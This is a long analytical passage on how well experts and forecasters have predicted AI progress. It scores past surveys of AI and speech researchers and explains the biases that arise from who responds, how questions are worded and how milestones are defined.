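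The largest errors may be in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Each of those problems carries a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found more optimism among its experts, who gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026. If it is correct, the survey's median was about 28 years too late. Mathematicians have not confirmed the solution, and Todd says this could take several years. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October.

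Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he argued in 2025 that AI might soon match people at most work, so his article isn't a neutral count. But he includes his own mistakes, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment and economic output by now.

### Forecasts that were about right or too early

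Longer-range forecasts from an earlier survey were much more accurate. In 2016 AI researchers estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible, using the same definition of "feasible" as Grace and colleagues. Levermore (2023) checked these forecasts in February 2023. Because the definition allows a laboratory up to a year to achieve a milestone, he compared the milestones publicly achieved by then with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He roughly estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 to be achieved, and judged that 10 had been. He thought the true number could be from 7 to 15, because some milestones were hard to judge and laboratories may have kept successes secret.

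The forecasters' Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. Multiplying all their expected waiting times by 1.5 would have raised it to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29. This suggests that their dates had no large bias in either direction.

A score of 0.21 isn't impressive in itself. Ten of the 32 milestones happened, which is about 31%. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would have scored

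$$0.3125 \times (1 - 0.3125) \approx 0.21$$

That forecaster would have needed to know the rate in advance, but knowing it would have helped only a little. Giving every milestone a chance of 9 in 32, the rate the researchers expected, would have scored 0.22. The researchers therefore predicted well how many milestones would be reached, but a forecaster who knew only that number could have scored almost as well without knowing anything about the milestones.

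The researchers did know something about which milestones would come first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. He shuffled them only once, but the average over all possible shuffles, about 0.27, is still clearly worse than 0.21. His method may also have been too harsh on the researchers, because he rounded most forecasts down. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted their forecast for five and a half years as 10%.

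The errors differed by subject:

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016, years | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
| Win at Angry Birds | 4 | No |
| Win at StarCraft | 5 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 5.5 | No |
| Write good Python code | 10 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 10 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 10 | Yes |

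Writing text and code came sooner than the researchers had expected, and games and robotics came later. The median forecast was within five and a half years for eight of the 32 milestones, and four of those had been achieved. The other four were three games and folding laundry. The median forecast for Angry Birds, a mobile game in which players fire birds at buildings, was only four years.

By August 2026, ten years on, 28 of the 32 median dates had passed, so a new count would be a much better test. The forecasts for the mathematics milestones already look far too late. The researchers' median forecast was 35 years (2051) for winning the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and 50 years (2066) for proving and generating top theorems. In 2025, AI performed at gold-medal level in a comparable competition for school students. If the open problems that Todd mentions include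 theorems worthy of a leading journal, AI may already have met much of the harder milestone about forty years early. It is less clear whether AI can also choose important theorems to prove.

The result also depends on the type of question. Levermore used fixed-probability answers. The survey's fixed-year questions often produced later dates, so using those answers would have made the researchers look more pessimistic.

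Some forecasts of AI's best results have been too optimistic. The AI Digest survey asked 421 people, most of them in junior positions or outside AI, for the best scores by the end of 2025:

| Test | Median forecast | Best score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.10 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% | −20.0 |
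| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |

Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. On FrontierMath, the AI Digest's respondents correctly expected about 40% by the end of 2025, while most of the institute's panel later expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The groups also had different beliefs about AI in general. Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The direction of an error can therefore depend on who makes the forecast, even for the same test.

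Some of the forecasting error on Cybench, a hacking test, came from confusing what AI could do with what companies would publish. According to Epoch AI, many respondents thought companies would hesitate to report high scores because such scores might attract unwelcome attention.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described very fast AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. They raised this estimate to about 75% when more data arrived in July 2026. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's figure. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they had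 little reason to make themselves look too optimistic.

Competition organisers can also record forecasts of this kind. The M competitions test methods for forecasting quantities such as sales. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos registered ten predictions about the fourth competition two and a half months before it ended (*Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition*, 2020). They submitted ten more about the fifth five days before it began (*Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition*, 2022). The later set is the better test because the organisers could not have learned from the entries. Both sets are about the results of a whole competition, and the three had studied earlier ones. Twenty predictions by the same three people would be too few to establish a general bias, whichever way they erred.

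### What best explains the pattern

Some forecasts of a field's best result were much too low, but the scoring of the 2016 survey and *AI 2027* shows that not all were. Several other factors could explain the errors at least as well as the difference between an engineer's own system and the best in her field.

Perhaps AI simply moves faster than other fields. The 2022 tournament allows a comparison, because it also asked about climate technology:

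| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median forecast | Superforecasters' median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Both groups were far too optimistic about both technologies, so forecasters don't underestimate progress in every field. But AI is too broad a category to explain the difference, because people underestimated progress in text and mathematics but overestimated it in several games and in folding laundry. Having to build physical things might slow progress, which would explain the overestimates for hydrogen plants and laundry robots, but not for StarCraft or Angry Birds.

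The climate questions also differ from the AI ones because the amount of carbon dioxide captured is a total for all plants, and one excellent plant can't raise it much if the others open late. We should therefore expect forecasts of the total to be too optimistic, as they are for individual projects. On an AI test, a single system can set a record however badly the others do. This supports the distinction between a typical result and the best one, but there are exceptions. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' combined revenue, even though it is a total. One of the computing questions that Prieto studied asked about the most powerful chip for the money, which is a best result, yet forecasts in that category were too high overall.

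How far ahead people were forecasting explains less. Prieto found that forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those under a year ahead. The spring 2026 panel nearly missed within three weeks, while the 2016 survey was about right after more than five years. Accuracy is not the same as the direction of error, but if long horizons were the problem, the longer forecasts should have been less accurate.

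Another possible explanation is that AI companies can train their systems for a particular test but have much less control over how the technology performs in the world. Test scores would then rise faster than expected without an equal rise in usefulness. This would fit the AI Digest respondents' overestimate of Americans' concern about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. However, forecasters also underestimated revenue and solutions to open mathematical problems, which companies can't easily fake. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, even though companies paid close attention to that test.

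The timing of the forecasts explains more of the misses. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would continue, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts were too low. When progress slows, people who expect recent trends to continue will be too optimistic instead. This may explain why an analysis of 64 Metaculus questions in 2021, which Prieto cites, found weak signs that forecasts had been too optimistic about AI, while the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were mostly too low.

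The best-of-many effect could still contribute, though not quite as in the example of 50 teams. People who forecast an AI test usually know the current record, so they don't have to infer it from a typical team's score. But they can still underestimate how many new teams will try to beat it and how many new methods teams will use. If they do, progress should outpace forecasts mainly in subjects that suddenly attract many teams. That might be why AI reached the forecast level earlier than expected in text and code but not in Angry Birds, since far more money went into language models than into playing Angry Birds.

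Todd's comparison of groups fits this explanation too. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. A company leader is partly predicting what her own company will build, while a superforecaster is predicting the best that any company will build. However, leaders may also know more about unreleased systems, and they have an incentive to impress investors. To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask the same people to predict both their own system's score and the winning score, which none of these studies did.

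## How respondents and questions change a survey's result

When survey respondents predict when a field will reach some score, misjudging what current methods can achieve makes their dates wrong. Suppose the best system scores 70 today, the record rises by 2 points a year, and respondents must predict when some system will reach 90. The right answer is ten years. A respondent who thinks today's methods can reach 75 will answer seven and a half years, which is two and a half years too early. If the record rose by only half a point a year, the same 5-point overestimate would make her answer ten years too early.

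A mistake about the pace of progress matters more for distant targets. Suppose the record is 70 and rises by about 2 points a year. A respondent who knows the record but expects 3 points a year will predict a score of 80 less than two years too early, and a score of 90 more than three years too early.

Her mistakes can also cancel out. If she thinks today's methods can reach 75 but expects gains of only 1.5 points a year, she will answer exactly ten years. This combination is plausible because people who overrate their own systems can still underrate what a whole field will achieve. A correct date is therefore only weak evidence that the respondent understood the field.

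### Errors that a larger sample can't remove

We can write the year that respondent $i$ gives as

$$y_i = T + b + e_i$$

Here $T$ is the year in which the field will really reach the milestone, $b$ is the bias that respondents share, and $e_i$ is the respondent's personal error, which averages zero. If the personal errors are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average of $n$ answers is

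$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

More respondents shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. Suppose the shared bias makes answers five years too early and personal errors have a standard deviation of 20 years:

| Respondents | Personal error left in the average, years | Typical total error, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

The survey of 2,500 people would report a 95% confidence interval of less than a year on either side of a date that is five years too early. The interval measures only how precisely we know the average respondent's opinion. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own results. Their interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, even though respondents' predictions had not converged.

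Errors that respondents share can be large. In 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, a similar group's forecast reached 50% by 2047. These years are 13 years apart, so if both are best guesses at the same date, at least one is wrong by six and a half years or more. The samples (738 and 2,778 people) were too large for individual errors to explain much of the difference. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have given respondents good reasons to change their minds. But if its release taught them something important, most of them had been missing the same information in 2022.

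### Who enters a field

A group can share a bias because of who joined it. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, the research group behind most of the surveys discussed below, makes this argument about AI researchers. People's forecasts depend partly on their knowledge and partly on other things, such as their general optimism. Those who already expect fast progress are more likely to choose a career in AI. Training adds to their knowledge but doesn't necessarily remove their optimism, so AI researchers will tend to forecast earlier dates for AI advances than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would.

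Suppose optimism follows a normal curve and only people above the average enter the field. The mean of the upper half of a normal curve is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8$$

standard deviations above the overall mean. If differences in optimism spread equally informed people's dates with a standard deviation of 20 years, the field's average date will be 16 years too early.

This is an extreme case, because pay, ability and chance also affect which careers people choose. If half the population still enters the field, but optimism has a correlation of only 0.3 with whatever determines who enters, the bias is 0.3 × 16, or about five years.

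AI Impacts looked for this bias in a collection of published predictions. It compared AI researchers who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, with those who did not. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner. But the collection held only 13 statements by AGI researchers since 2000 and 16 by other AI researchers, so a few more statements could have changed the gap greatly.

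AI Impacts also argues that most of such a bias would be in the smaller group. Suppose one AI researcher in ten works on AGI, and the average forecast across all AI researchers is right. If the two groups' average forecasts are 20 years apart, the AGI researchers' average is 18 years too early and everyone else's is two years too late. A survey that sampled the groups in proportion would still get the right average, but one that drew half of its respondents from each group would get an average eight years too early.

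Something other than selection may explain the gap, as AI Impacts concedes. AGI researchers may know more about how close AGI is, in which case their earlier dates are more accurate. Wishful thinking or the planning fallacy could also produce the gap after people join the field. To separate these explanations, we would need to know what researchers believed before they chose their careers, or wait to see whose dates were right.

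*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports the 2016 survey of AI researchers, found that neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when a researcher expected machines to do every task. Where researchers had studied as undergraduates mattered much more. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 30 years among those who had studied in Asia, and after 74 years among those who had studied in North America. All of them had published at the same two machine learning conferences, so a difference in technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the 44-year gap. This is some indirect evidence for the first step of AI Impacts' argument, that forecasts depend heavily on things other than expertise. It doesn't show that those things also decide who enters the field.

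Researchers in neighbouring fields disagreed much less. In a 2017 survey, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked almost the same question and got a median answer of 2065 from robotics experts and 2061 from AI experts. The comparable figure for the machine learning researchers was 2057. If optimism strongly affects which of these fields people choose, the effect is barely visible in these medians.

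### Who replies

Even if a field is unbiased, a survey of it will be biased if people with certain views are more likely to reply. If a fraction $r$ of those invited respond, the resulting error is

$$(1-r)(\bar y_{\text{replied}} - \bar y_{\text{did not}})$$

Suppose people who reply expect a milestone five years sooner, on average, than people who don't. With a 10% response rate, the survey's average is 4.5 years earlier than the average of everyone invited. With a 50% response rate, it is 2.5 years earlier. If the two groups have the same average, a low response rate does not bias the survey's average.

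| Survey of AI researchers | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys (the last with 738 respondents) invited authors from the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. From 2023 the organisers added four more venues. This probably had little effect on the results, because authors from the new and old venues held similar opinions. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a different team ran the 2019 survey and changed many of the questions. The 2019 survey's forecast dates therefore don't belong in a series with the others.

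AI Impacts published its December 2024 survey only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The dates respondents gave were 21 months old when the survey came out, so they can't reflect anything researchers learned from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

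AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends these response rates as normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but about 10% would be typical for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Another survey of AI researchers, larger than the one in 2023, had a response rate of 4%, and a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers got 327 replies from a target population of 6,323, or 5%. But a normal response rate doesn't show that a survey is unbiased, because other surveys may be biased too.

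Comparing the people who replied with those who didn't is a better test. The 2016 team looked up public information about a random sample of 399 researchers who had not responded. These non-respondents differed little from the respondents in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. This rules out a large bias from those characteristics, but the team couldn't look up what the non-respondents thought about AI.

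In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate, and those who replied again expected earlier dates. Suppose 40% of those invited had studied in Asia, and that they expected the milestone 44 years sooner than everyone else. They would make up about 34% of respondents, and the average date would be about three years too late. This error is in the opposite direction to the optimism that AI Impacts expects from selection into the field.

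Critics worry more that people who fear AI are keener to take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the later questions. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence that worried people did not produce the 5% figure, but weaker evidence about the forecast dates, since someone can expect AI soon without worrying about it.

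The Czech site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a recent series of video interviews that shows how a hand-picked group differs from this. Palisade Research, a non-profit, used its own contacts to approach current and former employees of leading AI companies. Those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and a disproportionate share worked on safety. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. We can learn from these interviews why some insiders are worried, but we can't use them to estimate how many are.

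A survey can also underrepresent part of a field. The 2024 survey invited people who had recently published, and leading AI companies have been publishing less, so its organisers think it probably includes too few of their researchers. METR's trial of AI tools had a similar problem when developers who relied on AI declined to take part. If the missing researchers expect faster progress, the survey's dates are later than they would be if it represented the whole field. This might make the dates less accurate if company researchers are better informed, or more accurate if they are more optimistic.

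### Asking for a year or a probability

Fixed-probability questions ask for a year, and fixed-year questions ask for a probability. A consistent person's answers to the two would match. In 2016 the researchers randomly assigned respondents to one wording or the other, so any large difference between the groups must come from the wording.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the results for "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's name for machines that outdo people at every task. Respondents who had to name the year with a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years from then. Respondents who had to give the probability within 40 years gave a median of 30%. (The researchers had meant to ask about 50 years, but made a typing error.)

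We can roughly convert the second answer into a date. The median probability rose from 10% after 20 years to 30% after 40. If the yearly chance of reaching the milestone after year 40 equalled its average between years 20 and 40, the total probability would pass 50% at about year 67. On this assumption, changing the wording moves the date by 27 years.

The effect was smaller for milestones that respondents thought were close:

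| Machines replace | 50% year, asked directly | 50% year implied by the median probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 10 years | 10 years |
| Retail salespeople | 13.5 years | About 17 years |
| Surgeons | 30 years | 50 years |
| AI researchers | 50 years | Well over 50 years |

For AI researchers, the median probability within 50 years was only 10%, when a consistent group would have said 50%.

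The pattern persisted in 2023, when the forecast chance of high-level machine intelligence passed 50% in 2040 (after 17 years) with fixed-probability questions and in 2057 (after 34 years) with fixed-year questions. Grace and colleagues combined the two to get the survey's headline date of 2047.

Nobody has shown why this happens. People asked for a year may imagine how the milestone will come about, while those asked for a probability may remember that it might not. People may also be reluctant to give high probabilities for years that sound close. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues say that earlier research gives no clear guidance on which wording is more accurate, so they averaged the results from the two. Averaging is reasonable without grounds for preferring either wording, but the true date may not lie between the two estimates.

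The definition of the milestone also affects the result. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 that defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2016 survey required machines to be better and cheaper at every task. Earlier surveys had given median dates between 2035 and 2050, and the most comparable figure in the 2016 survey was 2057. Because the 2016 survey set a harder target, its later date does not show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

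### Every task or every job

The largest effect comes from asking about jobs instead of tasks. Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. Others gave dates for "full automation of labour", the point when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap, years |
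|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task before they could do every occupation, which makes no sense if we take the definitions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come first or at the same time. In 2016, respondents even put high-level machine intelligence ten years before the automation of AI researchers (medians of 40 and 50 years).

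The gap also appears in the simple medians for 2016, so the method of combining answers didn't create it. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years for all tasks and 90 for all occupations. When respondents were instead asked for the chance by fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This seems too small a change to account for a 70-year gap, unless respondents thought a disaster was very likely. The other difference is that respondents to the question about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought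 of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

Those earlier questions may have made respondents think of obstacles they would otherwise have missed, in which case the later dates are better considered. An engineer who remembers only five of her system's ten parts will similarly be too confident that it will work. But thinking about one job that is hard to automate could also make respondents too pessimistic. Someone who has just named "priest" as the last job to go may give the date when she expects people to accept robot priests, even though the question excluded jobs where being human is an advantage in itself.

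As a third method, the surveys asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another 20 at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for every task than to the 93 forecast for every occupation.

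This agreement supports the earlier date less than it seems to. Each projection covers only one research area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median. The method also relies on researchers' own estimates of how far they have come, so optimism about current performance would affect it too. If the researcher's area had covered only a quarter of the distance in those ten years, it would need another 30 years instead of 20.

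Both of these gaps are larger than the error that a plausible amount of optimism would cause. The thesis students in an earlier section took about 64% longer than they had predicted. If AI researchers were just as optimistic about their whole field, the 24 years they gave in 2023 would become 39, and the date would move from 2047 to 2062. That 15-year error is slightly less than the 17 years between the two ways of asking for a date, and less than a quarter of the 69 years between the answers about tasks and about occupations. The scoring of the 2016 milestones suggests that the researchers were much less optimistic than this, at least over the first few years.

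If the questions about tasks and occupations describe the same event, at least one of the 2023 dates is wrong by more than 34 years. Adjusting either date for a few years of optimism would help little until we knew which one to correct.

This makes it easy to choose a convenient headline figure. The forum post *2022 ai expert survey results* gave 37 years as the main figure and added that this figure "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation. Readers who saw only the 37-year figure could easily have thought that the field agreed on a date around 2059.

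Changes over time are more informative than any single date, because subtracting one survey from another removes any constant effect of wording. Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date when machines could do every task moved 19 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 38 years earlier, so researchers almost certainly came to expect AI sooner, though it is harder to say by how much. From 2022 to 2023, forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, while the date for every task moved by 13 years and the date for every occupation by 48. These results could be consistent, because the date when machines can do everything depends on the hardest tasks. But respondents may also have answered the broad questions from a general impression of how fast AI was moving, which could change much more quickly than their views about specific tasks such as folding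 laundry.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers can misjudge their colleagues' views as well as the future. The 2016 survey asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. According to AI Impacts, more than half chose "not much", even though the forecasts varied widely. The median forecast was 28 years for researchers who had been undergraduates in China and 76 years for those who had been undergraduates in the United States.

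This suggests, but doesn't prove, that many respondents didn't know how divided their field was. "Not much" is vague, and people near the middle of a wide range are close to the typical answer. If half of the forecasts were within 15 years of the median, half of the respondents could reasonably say that they did not disagree much about something 40 years away. It would be better to ask each researcher to guess the median answer. We could then calculate the guess's signed error, as we would for a predicted score.

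In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These results also hint that researchers who attribute such concerns to misunderstandings may not realise how many of their colleagues share them. The two results don't contradict each other, though, because respondents may have been thinking of the general public.

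A median can also hide disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the expert panel's median estimate was a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. Someone who had talked to only one of these groups would have badly misjudged the panel's views.

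Surveys are most useful for correcting mistakes about what researchers believe. AI Impacts says that people often used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about human extinction. Surveys of AI researchers showed that this was false, and they would have done so even if every probability in them was a bad forecast, because they directly record what researchers say they believe. They are only indirect evidence of when a machine will exist.

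Wrong ideas about colleagues can also affect the answers themselves. Suppose every researcher privately expects a milestone in 20 years but thinks that the others expect it in 40. If each gives the supposed opinion of the others a quarter of the weight, to avoid looking foolish or out of respect for their judgement, they will all answer

$$0.75 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 40 = 25 \text{ years}$$

The survey will show respondents all agreeing on a number that none of them privately believes. In the error model this is a shared bias, so inviting more people won't reveal it.

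Publishing the result could reduce the problem at first, because researchers would learn that their colleagues expect 25 years rather than 40. But if a breakthrough then cut everyone's private estimate to ten years, and they still gave the published 25 years a quarter of the weight in their answers, the next survey's result would be nearly 14 years. Recent invitations from AI Impacts have included links to its past surveys, so some respondents may have seen earlier forecasts before giving their own.

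## What five surveys of speech researchers show

Most of the dates that AI researchers gave AI Impacts are still in the future, so we can't check them. Speech researchers first answered a similar survey in 1997, and most of the dates they gave have passed. They answered the same questions again in 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2021, so we can also see how their expectations changed.

Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield (not the psychologist Don Moore), ran the surveys at a workshop on speech recognition organised by the IEEE, an engineers' association. He gave attendees twelve statements, such as "TV closed captioning is automatic and pervasive", and asked them to write the year in which each would become true, or an X for "never" (Moore, 2005, *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*). He didn't specify a probability, but most people probably gave their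 best guess, which is close to the year by which they thought the statement had a 50% chance of being true.

Later surveys added more statements, up to thirty, but Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, base their overall figures on the original twelve:

| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Years ahead | "Never" | Signed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
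| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% | 22% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% | 4% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% | 21% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% | 11% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% | 62% |

Between 1997 and 2009, the median predicted date moved 18 years later. It would have moved 12 years if researchers had always expected the typical event to be 13 years away, so they thought it was six years further away in 2009 than in 1997. Over the next 12 years, the median moved only two years later, so the typical event came ten years closer.

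Some respondents may have been giving a habitual answer. In both the 1997 and 2003 surveys, the most common dates were about ten years ahead. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

### One answer of 3001

A few people gave extremely late dates, such as the year 5001, so the choice between means and medians matters. Moore first reported overall means, which were 2056 in 1997 and 2055 in 2003, and concluded that researchers had become neither more nor less optimistic. But the median date rose by ten years over the same period.

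For automatic TV captions, the mean moved from 2031 to 2018, which Moore took as a sign of growing optimism. But somebody in 1997 had answered 3001. About 75 people gave a year for this statement, so without that answer the 1997 mean would have been about

$$\frac{75 \times 2031 - 3001}{74} \approx 2018$$

which is the same as in 2003. The median moved slightly later, from 2010 to 2012.

The printed table of medians also contains a mistake for this statement. It gives the 1997 median as 2010 but lists it as "+3" years from the survey instead of 13. The "+3" is probably the misprint, since a median of 2000 would be surprisingly early for answers that averaged about 2018.

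### Which dates were too early

The medians for ten of the original statements were:

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Most automated telephone systems accept speech | 2002 | 2008 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| People normally book flights by talking to a machine | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
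| Voice control is as common in cars as power windows | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
| TV captions are automatic and pervasive | 2010 | 2012 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Machines transcribe courts and parliaments | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A court rejects a recording that a computer might have made | 2020 | 2020 | 2025 | 2035 | 2025 |
| Machines transcribe as accurately as the average person | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
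| A machine can pass as human in a ten-minute phone chat | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |

The other two statements, both partly jokes, were that nobody would need speech research any more and that people would often miss work because they were hoarse from talking to computers. Most respondents answered "never" to both until 2021.

By 2021, nine of these ten dates from 1997 had passed. The typical respondent in 2021 thought that, of those nine events, only dictation on PCs and speech input on telephone systems had happened.

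Other evidence supports this for voice recognition at home. Amazon began selling its Echo speaker to the general public in June 2015, according to Moore's timeline in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*. Voice recognition can't have become common in homes through such speakers before then, so the 1997 survey's median estimate of 2007 was probably at least eight years too early. The 2009 survey's median of 2020 looks about right.

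Dictation is harder to judge. Windows has included a dictation program since 2007, so on a literal reading the statement may have come true long before 2020. Respondents to the later surveys may have been thinking of dictation that worked well or that people used. In 2015 they disagreed even about whether it had already happened, with one person dating it to 2002 and another to 2050.

TV captions have the same problem. Services such as YouTube, Zoom and Google Meet now produce captions automatically, but *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that the worst of the seven services tested got 31% of words wrong on average, on fairly clear recordings. The statement was about television rather than online video, and its wording required captions to be automatic and pervasive but did not require them to be accurate.

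Most of these statements describe what people use rather than what the best system can do. In *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, an earlier paper on the first four surveys, Moore and Marxer report that respondents had come to doubt the statement about booking flights because websites were easier to use. In 2015, 41% said it would never come true. The statement could be false even if a machine were very good at taking bookings.

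The use of dictation can lag behind its performance. Stanford News (2016) reported an experiment in which people entered text almost three times as fast by speaking as by typing, yet most people in a survey of the public published that year still preferred typing. The early dates from 1997 are therefore good evidence that researchers overestimated demand for speech technology, but weaker evidence that they overestimated its achievable performance.

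### Which dates were too late

Respondents seem to have underestimated how soon their own methods would change. For decades most speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of hidden states that produce the sounds we hear. In 2003, the median respondent expected most systems to have stopped using them by 2040, and 41% said this would never happen. By 2021 the median answer was 2025, and nobody answered "never".

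*On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) described an IBM system that set a new accuracy record using an encoder-decoder, a neural network that turns sound into text without a hidden Markov model. This suggests that the date forecast in 2003 was too late, although one system doesn't show what most systems use.

They may also have been too pessimistic about telephones that translate between two speakers. The median prediction in 2003 was 2030, but Microsoft launched Skype Translator in December 2014. Respondents in 2015 still gave a median of 2035, so they must have wanted something better than Skype Translator. If so, the date depends on how good the translation has to be, which the statement didn't specify.

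Of the ten original statements in the table above, only the ten-minute telephone chat had an earlier median in 2021 than in 1997. The median was 2050 in the first three surveys, then 2035 and 2030 in the next two. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that could converse by telephone, and people worried that it would deceive users. The demonstration doesn't establish whether the statement was already true, because that would require testing such a system in ten-minute conversations with people who didn't know what they were talking to.

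### Human parity in transcription

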